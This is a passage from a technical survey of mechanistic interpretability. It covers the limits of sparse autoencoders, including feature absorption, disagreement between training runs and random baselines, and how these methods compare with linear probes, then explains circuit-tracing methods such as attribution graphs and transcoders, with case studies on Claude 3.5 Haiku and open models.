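Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in such cases and reproduced it in a toy experiment with four features, each a known direction at right angles to the others. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another. Since the toy features were directions by construction, absorption is a fault of the method and not evidence against the idea that features are directions. The researchers found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published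 ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser dictionaries.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. A feature for deception could fail to activate on an arbitrary set of deceptive statements, and examining the texts that do activate it would not reveal that it fails on others.

The most promising fix for absorption so far is Matryoshka training, the nested design that Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope 2. The small inner dictionary must reconstruct activations without the narrow features outside it, so training favors keeping "starts with S" active on "short". In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the design had made substantial progress on absorption.

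### Is there one correct dictionary?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set of features canonical, meaning that it is unique and complete and that its features cannot be broken down further. They tested completeness and indivisibility mainly on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

Researchers looked for gaps in a smaller dictionary by adding features from a larger one and measuring whether reconstruction improved. A dictionary of 1,536 features contained 657 with no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these usually improved reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information entirely rather than just describing it more coarsely.

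To see whether features could be broken down, the team trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary instead of on activations. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Another language model, given only descriptions of a feature's parts, picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

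The sparsity penalty encourages these combined features too. A dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, but a blue square then activates two of them. If the dictionary has nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. Larger dictionaries have room for all nine. The evidence that "Einstein" is only a combination of parts is incomplete, because the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The study also covered just two models and no dictionary close to the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's largest.

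Tests of whether the features are unique had similarly poor results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other, and counted the feature as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

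For a small model, Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30%. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between training runs. This is evidence against the idea that the model has a fixed set of features, far more than any one dictionary can hold, and that each run learns a different selection of them. That idea would explain why unmatched features can be interpretable, but it also implies that larger dictionaries should normally overlap more.

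The amount of disagreement also depends on how researchers train the dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, and the older ReLU design was more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary can perform well in use without having reproducible features.

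These findings weaken the claim that a model has one definite list of features that an autoencoder can recover. Individual directions may still be meaningful, because there could be several equally good ways to choose a dictionary from the many meaningful directions in an activation space.

### Interpretable features from untrained networks

A method's results are weak evidence of what a model has learned if the method does equally well on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. As a control, they also fed a trained model new random numbers for every token, so that no word had a consistent embedding.

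They then scored 100 features from each dictionary. A language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts were ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, as Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer transformer.

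The result is understandable because even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time. Words in ordinary text are also sparse, meaning that any given word is usually absent. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for one particular word, and such a feature is very easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The best reply to the criticism is that trained models do yield more abstract features, but the usual scores do not reflect this. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is active even on photographs, so it is clearly more than a detector for one word. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming dictionaries capture only what a random network contains.

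Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the criticism from random models to random dictionaries. They kept the model trained but forced either the feature directions or the pattern of feature activity to take random values. On three common measures, these crippled dictionaries came close to the real ones:

| Measure | Random baseline | Trained dictionary |
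|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

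The last row of the table is the most troubling because it comes from interventions rather than lists of texts. An average score on a standard editing task is evidently too weak a test. The tests of Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error feature were stricter because they checked for specific, unlikely outcomes. Such evidence can still support an individual feature, but researchers have to gather it one feature at a time.

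### Simpler tools on the same tasks

Researchers who can't check a dictionary against the truth can still ask whether it helps them do something. The usual competitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects examples, labels each as harmful or harmless, records the activations x and trains a list of weights w and an offset b so that

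score = w · x + b

is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The weights define a direction in activation space, so a probe and a dictionary feature are similar objects. The difference is that the researcher chooses the probe's concept in advance and supplies labels for it, while an autoencoder receives no labels and has to cover everything at once.

Smith and colleagues compared the dictionary with a full probe on requests to a Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights. They expected the dictionary to do best on unfamiliar data, because a few clean features seemed less likely than a full probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They therefore tested both on new collections of requests, with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safety training) that were not in those examples.

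The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of scoring a random harmful request above a random harmless one. No single dictionary feature could properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

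Part of the reason is that the dictionary had discarded useful information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. They also considered the possibility that "harmful intent" depends so much on the labellers' judgment that even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of features for it, and they suspected a mixture of causes. This project and similar results elsewhere led the team to make basic autoencoder research a lower priority.

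Other researchers found much the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study of probing under difficult conditions, reports that dictionaries sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

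Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts, again with Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, and gave methods that need labels 144 examples per concept. A language model judged the steered answers on how well they expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The averages were:

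| Method | Detection (AUROC, 0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

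Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the average activation on texts containing a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It outperformed the dictionary features on both tasks.

The low detection score for dictionary features chosen by label reflects the quality of the labels as much as that of the features. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose a feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, and they acknowledge that the automatically written labels were often shallow. But even the higher score is only slightly better than the 0.914 achieved by simply counting words.

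Choosing the feature with examples did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was still unfair to dictionaries. With their procedure for selecting and labelling features, dictionaries came close to LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model, which had scored 0.615 in the original benchmark. Dictionaries therefore contain better steering directions than the first test suggested. But the procedure needs supervision, so it gives up much of the advantage of a method that works without labels.

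### Finding what nobody thought to look for

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already named. The strongest defence of dictionaries is that they can discover concepts no one has named yet. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this case in a 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. On this view, comparisons with probes test dictionaries on the wrong task.

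Smith and colleagues found a good example in the same project that produced their negative results. When they looked for features that separated harmful from harmless requests, one of the best responded to question marks. The harmless requests included questions, while the harmful ones were all commands, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected the data and doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The correction also helped the probe they compared with the dictionary, so the comparison makes the dictionary look slightly worse than it was.

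A simpler method may be enough even here. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar success at finding accidental patterns without a dictionary. Smith and colleagues describe one way, which is to run a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and read the passages it scores highest.

The evidence from 2026 is suggestive but limited. Der and colleagues found a wrong-answer feature in their turn-averaged dictionary, which an auditor might not have thought to look for. However, they compared that dictionary only with ordinary ones, not with methods that use no dictionary.

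The defence is still reasonable, because features don't need to be as reliable for discovery as for monitoring. A feature that fails to activate in some relevant cases can still draw attention to a problem that researchers then confirm by other means, and it matters little that another training run would have produced different clues. But the defence still lacks a set of discoveries that researchers made with dictionaries and could not have made as easily without them.

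### Are features directions at all?

The probe results that are evidence against dictionaries also support the idea that models represent concepts as directions. A probe could easily read harmful intent along a single direction that the dictionary had failed to isolate. In AxBench, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction per concept, steered more than three times as well as the dictionary features.

Reading a concept along a direction does not show that the model uses that direction. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best detectors of concepts but steered the model worse than the dictionary features did. The spelling experiment by Chanin and colleagues is better evidence that the model uses a direction, because removing the "starts with S" component removed the effect on the model's answer.

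Other findings suggest that some features are not single directions. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features that together arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Engels and colleagues cite circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Character counts in one Claude model lie along a curve. A circle can place Monday next to both Sunday and Tuesday, which a set of separate directions does not express. Engels and colleagues describe a weaker hypothesis that allows for this, in which only some features are single directions.

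A dictionary has to cover a circle with several separate features, and nothing about the circle determines where one feature should end and the next begin. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different training runs might divide such shapes differently. If they are right, some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from the shape of the model's own representations, and training the same kind of autoencoder better would not remove it.

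## How is a circuit traced through a language model?

A dictionary of features doesn't show how the features interact. To explain why a model answers "Rome", researchers also have to trace the circuit, which means finding out which parts of the model acted on which others. They first built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers. Since 2024 they have increasingly used features instead, and Anthropic's 2025 method uses the active features to diagram how the model reached one answer.

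### Circuits made of whole components

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow used to find the early circuits. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a metric that measures how strongly the model shows it. They represent the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one reaches the input of another. Then they remove as many edges as they can without losing the behaviour.

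For example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The metric is the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of the rest. Researchers also need a corrupted prompt that does not elicit this behaviour. Here they use a starting year that ends in 01, so almost any ending gives a later year.

They decide what to remove by activation patching, the swap of activations between two prompts described earlier. If m is the metric, a is an activation on the original prompt and a′ is its value on the corrupted one, then

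effect of a = m(original prompt, with a replaced by a′) − m(original prompt)

Patching a head in this way changes what every later component receives from it. To test one edge, researchers change only what one later component receives from the head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this path patching. This works because the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can replace the head's term for a single late MLP layer and leave it unchanged for every other component.

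Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it replaces the value of one incoming edge at a time with its corrupted value and measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On the task about years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

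This success depended on the settings. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did badly when Conmy and colleagues patched with corrupted activations, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when they patched with zeros. In one case, the order in which ACDC tried the edges changed the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that patching results depend on details of the method.

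ACDC is also slow, because it has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect from a gradient, the slope of the metric with respect to each entry of the activation:

estimated effect of a = (a′ − a) · (gradient of m at a)

Suppose one entry changes from 2 to 5, and near 2 the metric rises by 0.1 per unit. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, but the true effect might be only 0.15 if the curve flattens out on the way to 5. Still, two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find gradients) give the estimates for every edge at once.

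In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used these estimates to rank edges and kept the highest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched those found by hand better than ACDC's did. But the estimates were poor. In a small model that completes documentation for computer code, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects, which tended to be about half as large as estimated. A rough ranking was evidently enough to reproduce the circuits found by hand, which are themselves imperfect. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimates to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

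### From heads and layers to features

A circuit of heads and layers shows where a behaviour is computed but explains little about it. Each head or MLP layer performs many unrelated functions, so knowing that MLP layer 9 matters does not show what it contributes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore used sparse autoencoder features as nodes. An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly, so they also made the reconstruction error a node, which ensures that the features and error add up to the true activation.

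The researchers tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small model, with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric compares the probabilities of "is" and "are". Attribution patching estimated most effects well but underestimated those in the earliest layers, so the researchers averaged the gradient at ten points between the two prompts' activations instead of measuring it at one.

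They scored a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring what share of the model's performance remained. A circuit of features preserved most of the performance with fewer than 100 nodes, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. This comparison overstates the advantage of features, because some of those nodes are error terms, each containing a list of numbers that nobody has interpreted. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely reduced performance.

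One circuit explains how the model chooses between "do" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect that "athlete" is singular. Others detect the boundary of the clause about the managers, and the model uses them to carry the information that "athlete" is singular to the end of the clause, where the model needs the verb. The circuit is a readable account of a grammatical rule, but Marks and colleagues cut it to 86 nodes to keep it small enough to label, which preserved only 21% of the performance.

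MLP layers also make circuits hard to trace. Imagine a neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of two earlier features. Raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron if q is 0, but raises its output from 0 to 1 if q is 1. The link from the first feature therefore has no fixed weight, and a real feature typically passes through many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that patching on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too.

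Their solution is the transcoder. It has the same two layers as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input x, instead of reproducing its own input:

loss = |MLP(x) − transcoder(x)|² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_F)

A transcoder feature does the work of many neurons in one step. It reads from the residual stream through its encoder weights e and writes to it along its decoder direction d. At a single token position, the direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer is

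contribution = f_i × (d_i · e_j)

The strength f_i depends on the prompt, but d_i · e_j is the same for every prompt and can be calculated from the weights alone. If f_i is 3 and d_i · e_j is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights. They rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features without knowing which were which. Of these, 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features seemed interpretable, so using transcoders instead of autoencoders did not make features harder to interpret. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) presents a similar transcoder-based approach.

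### Building a replacement for the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned these ideas into the method that most later work follows. They first changed the transcoder, because when every layer has its own dictionary, a concept that the model strengthens over several layers shows up as a chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

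A cross-layer transcoder collapses such chains. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If h(l) is the stream that layer l reads, z(l) is the list of feature strengths at that layer and y′(l) is the reconstructed MLP output, then

z(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) h(l))

y′(l) = D(1→l) z(1) + D(2→l) z(2) + … + D(l→l) z(l)

where E(l) is the table of encoder weights at layer l and D(k→l) holds the directions that features of layer k write at layer l. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off as a feature gets stronger. In a small research model with 18 layers, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. The shorter graphs are easier to read, but if the model really does strengthen "Copenhagen" layer by layer,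 they hide it.

The largest dictionary was for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. That dictionary has 30 million features across all layers, and about 235 of them are active on a typical token.

The next step is to put the cross-layer transcoder in place of all the MLP layers. The resulting replacement model is only a rough copy, because errors build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things:

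- the attention patterns, meaning how much each head takes from each position;
- the normalisation factors, by which the model rescales the stream before each layer reads it;
- the error, meaning the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction, at every layer and position.

They then hold the first two fixed and add the third back. The corrected version, which they call the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. It only ensures that the graph accounts for the whole output, including the part nobody can interpret.

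### What an edge in the graph means

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, introduce the method with a simple geography prompt. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

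To find out, the researchers draw an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the tokens' embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the linear weight from source to target. To obtain the weight, they add up every direct route from the directions the source writes to the encoder weights of the target. A route along the residual stream leaves a direction unchanged. A route through an attention head applies the head's fixed transformation and multiplies by the share of attention that the head gives to the source's position. Routes that pass through another feature don't count, since they appear in the graph as separate edges.

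The contributions to a target feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold is applied. That value is the dot product of the feature's encoder weights e with the residual stream, which is the sum of everything that embeddings, features and error terms have added to it. A dot product distributes over a sum: e · (u + v) = e · u + e · v. Each source's contribution is therefore the dot product of e with what that source added.

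This would fail in three places in the original model. MLP neurons respond to combinations of inputs, attention heads change where they take information from when their inputs change, and normalisation divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the whole stream. The local replacement model replaces the neurons with transcoder features and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold, which is applied after the feature's inputs are summed.

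The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. They describe a feature at the last token that promotes the answer "Austin":

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| "say a capital" | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| "Dallas", directly | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| a feature for another state | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| error terms | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 5.5 |

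If the feature's threshold is 1, the total exceeds it and the feature's strength is 5.5. The weight of 0.75 could come from a head that gives half its attention to the position of "Dallas", where the Texas feature is active. The head's transformed version of the Texas direction would then have a dot product of 1.5 with the target's encoder weights.

If the Texas feature were switched off, the frozen model would predict a strength of 2.5. The real model might give a different value, because its heads and normalisation could also change. An edge therefore describes the frozen model exactly but is a hypothesis about the original. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when the model gave its answer because they were suppressed.

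### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only those that matter most for the answer. They first ignore minus signs and convert each node's incoming edges into shares of their total. In the invented example, the total is 6.3, so Texas has a share of 48% and the direct edge from Dallas has just under 10%. If Dallas has an 80% share of the input to Texas, the route from Dallas through Texas has an influence of 0.8 × 0.48, or about 38%.

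To do this for routes of every length, researchers put the shares in a table P and calculate

influence = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where P² covers routes of two steps, P³ routes of three, and I is the identity matrix. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

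A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes. For example, when the 18-layer model completes an acronym for the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters here, so the researchers merge the three into one node. They have to judge what matters on each prompt, and none of the automatic methods the team tried could replace that judgment.

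The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has two main routes. One runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". The other runs from "capital" to "say a capital" and joins the first at "say Austin". A shortcut from "Dallas" also bypasses "Texas". Both original guesses were therefore partly right, at least for the replacement model.

After settling on the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

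They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas ones had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Activating features for places that are not American states could also change the answer, though in some cases only at greater strength.

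The Sacramento result is the best evidence in the example, because a shortcut from Dallas to Austin could not have produced it. The changes in other features are weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's layers at chosen values up to a certain depth, so some effects on features before that depth match the graph automatically. They also freeze the attention patterns during these tests. These problems affect the model's final answer less, and they treat that answer as their most important check.

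In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the strengths of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength, applying both changes across layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. Two different models therefore have a representation of the state that can determine which capital they name. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, such extreme strengths do not show how much of the usual answer comes through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut.

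### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains a single answer. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, compare these graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Transcoders may make it possible to generalise across prompts, because part of each edge does not depend on the prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, that part is the dot product of the target's encoder weights with the sum of everything the source writes in the layers between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this the virtual weight, V. However, overlapping features produce spurious virtual weights, some of them large and between features that are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest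 connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

They got a more sensible list by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)

The averages are taken over a large body of text. This correction removes spurious connections, but it also ranks some connections with a tiny V among the strongest, only because the two features often occur together. It misses suppression too, since a feature that reliably switches another off is never active at the same time. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task worked better. Most connections among the features active on two-digit addition made sense.

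### Tools that anyone can use

Anthropic keeps the dictionaries for its Claude models private, but its method is available through circuit-tracer, an open library that Hanna and Piotrowski developed in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The library draws a graph from a single prompt, whereas earlier open tools also needed a set of examples and a metric. Users can also prune the graph, label features and run interventions. In November 2025 it worked on models with up to 14 billion weights. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, now lists ready-made transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights and for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open 20-billion-weight model.

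Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers the same functions in a browser, with no programming. Its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report. The report describes experiments on small open models that reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, although some graphs contained too many error terms to follow. Cross-layer transcoders generally worked better than ordinary ones, even with the same number of weights. The improvement was not dramatic, however, and ordinary transcoders are easier to train.

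Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that one with five million features for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, provide an open library for this step. They trained a dictionary of about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. The library compresses the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4, which makes the job feasible for a university group, but only for a model far smaller than those most people use.

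### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention patterns makes the arithmetic exact, but it removes part of what researchers want to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token. The much older analysis of the induction circuit in small transformers explains more of this behaviour. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct.

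Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this gap. The score that a head gives a position depends on the stream at the current position, called the query side, and the stream at the position it might take information from, called the key side. If both are sums of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

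score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of a_i × b_j × (u_i · W v_j)

Here a_i and u_i are the strength and direction of a feature on the query side, b_j and v_j are the corresponding values for a feature on the key side, and W is a table of the head's weights. Further terms cover offsets and reconstruction errors. These query-key attributions show which pairs of features made a head attend to a position. With 100 active features on each side there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and examine the largest.

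Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge, which is hard if the two features it connects are several layers apart. With 20 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are 21 possibilities at each step and over four million routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. However, this means giving up transcoders, and with them the exact sums through MLP layers. They had tried two alternatives, but errors built up until error terms dominated the graph.

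In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy "Sally" respond to a feature on that token for names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had moved the information from "Aunt" forward to the name that follows it. When the researchers removed the feature from what the copying heads read on the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that backup heads had been compensating.

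In the multiple-choice example, the important heads respond to features for a correct answer, which are active on the option 1945. Suppressing these features on 1945 and adding them to a different option shifted the model's choice. The new method therefore helped explain why the heads responded to 1945, but error terms hid most of the earlier computation that identified it as correct.

Query-key attributions also explain attention scores better than they explain attention itself. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among all positions, so a position may receive the largest share because the others scored low. The method produces the scores for those other positions, but researchers have to look through them by hand. A single job may also be spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports early work on this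 possibility, which it calls attention superposition. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a different approach, which looks for a few interpretable subspaces in which a head's query and key sides match, without first training a dictionary.

These extensions have been slow to reach the open tools. CLT-Forge still freezes attention patterns, and Draye and colleagues list attention as an important next step.

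## What have circuit studies found?

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published the first large trial of attribution graphs, a set of ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which the Dallas example is the simplest. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The case studies are therefore good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but weak evidence of how often the model uses them. Researchers have since looked for some of the same mechanisms in open models, with mixed results.

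### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph for "rabbit" back to the newline token between the two lines. Features there for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

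When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the injection worked only at the newline token. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their dictionary lacked the right features or the model does not always plan.

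Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. They tested five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, starting with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows it.

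Only the model with 14 billion weights did this reliably, and its graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts where a model had failed made "an" more likely, even in the models with four and eight billion weights. The effect might have arisen because the "accountant" direction resembled the direction for "an", so the researchers repeated the test with all other features frozen. The effect became much weaker, which shows that it depended largely on intermediate features.

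On couplets, the same models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%. To test whether the words in between had adapted, the researchers kept steering towards the new rhyme but gave the model the beginning of its original second line. It produced the new rhyme about as often as before, so the steered words had led up to the rhyme no better than the original ones. In the graphs, features that detect the approaching end of a line cause the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. This resembles the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected in Claude.

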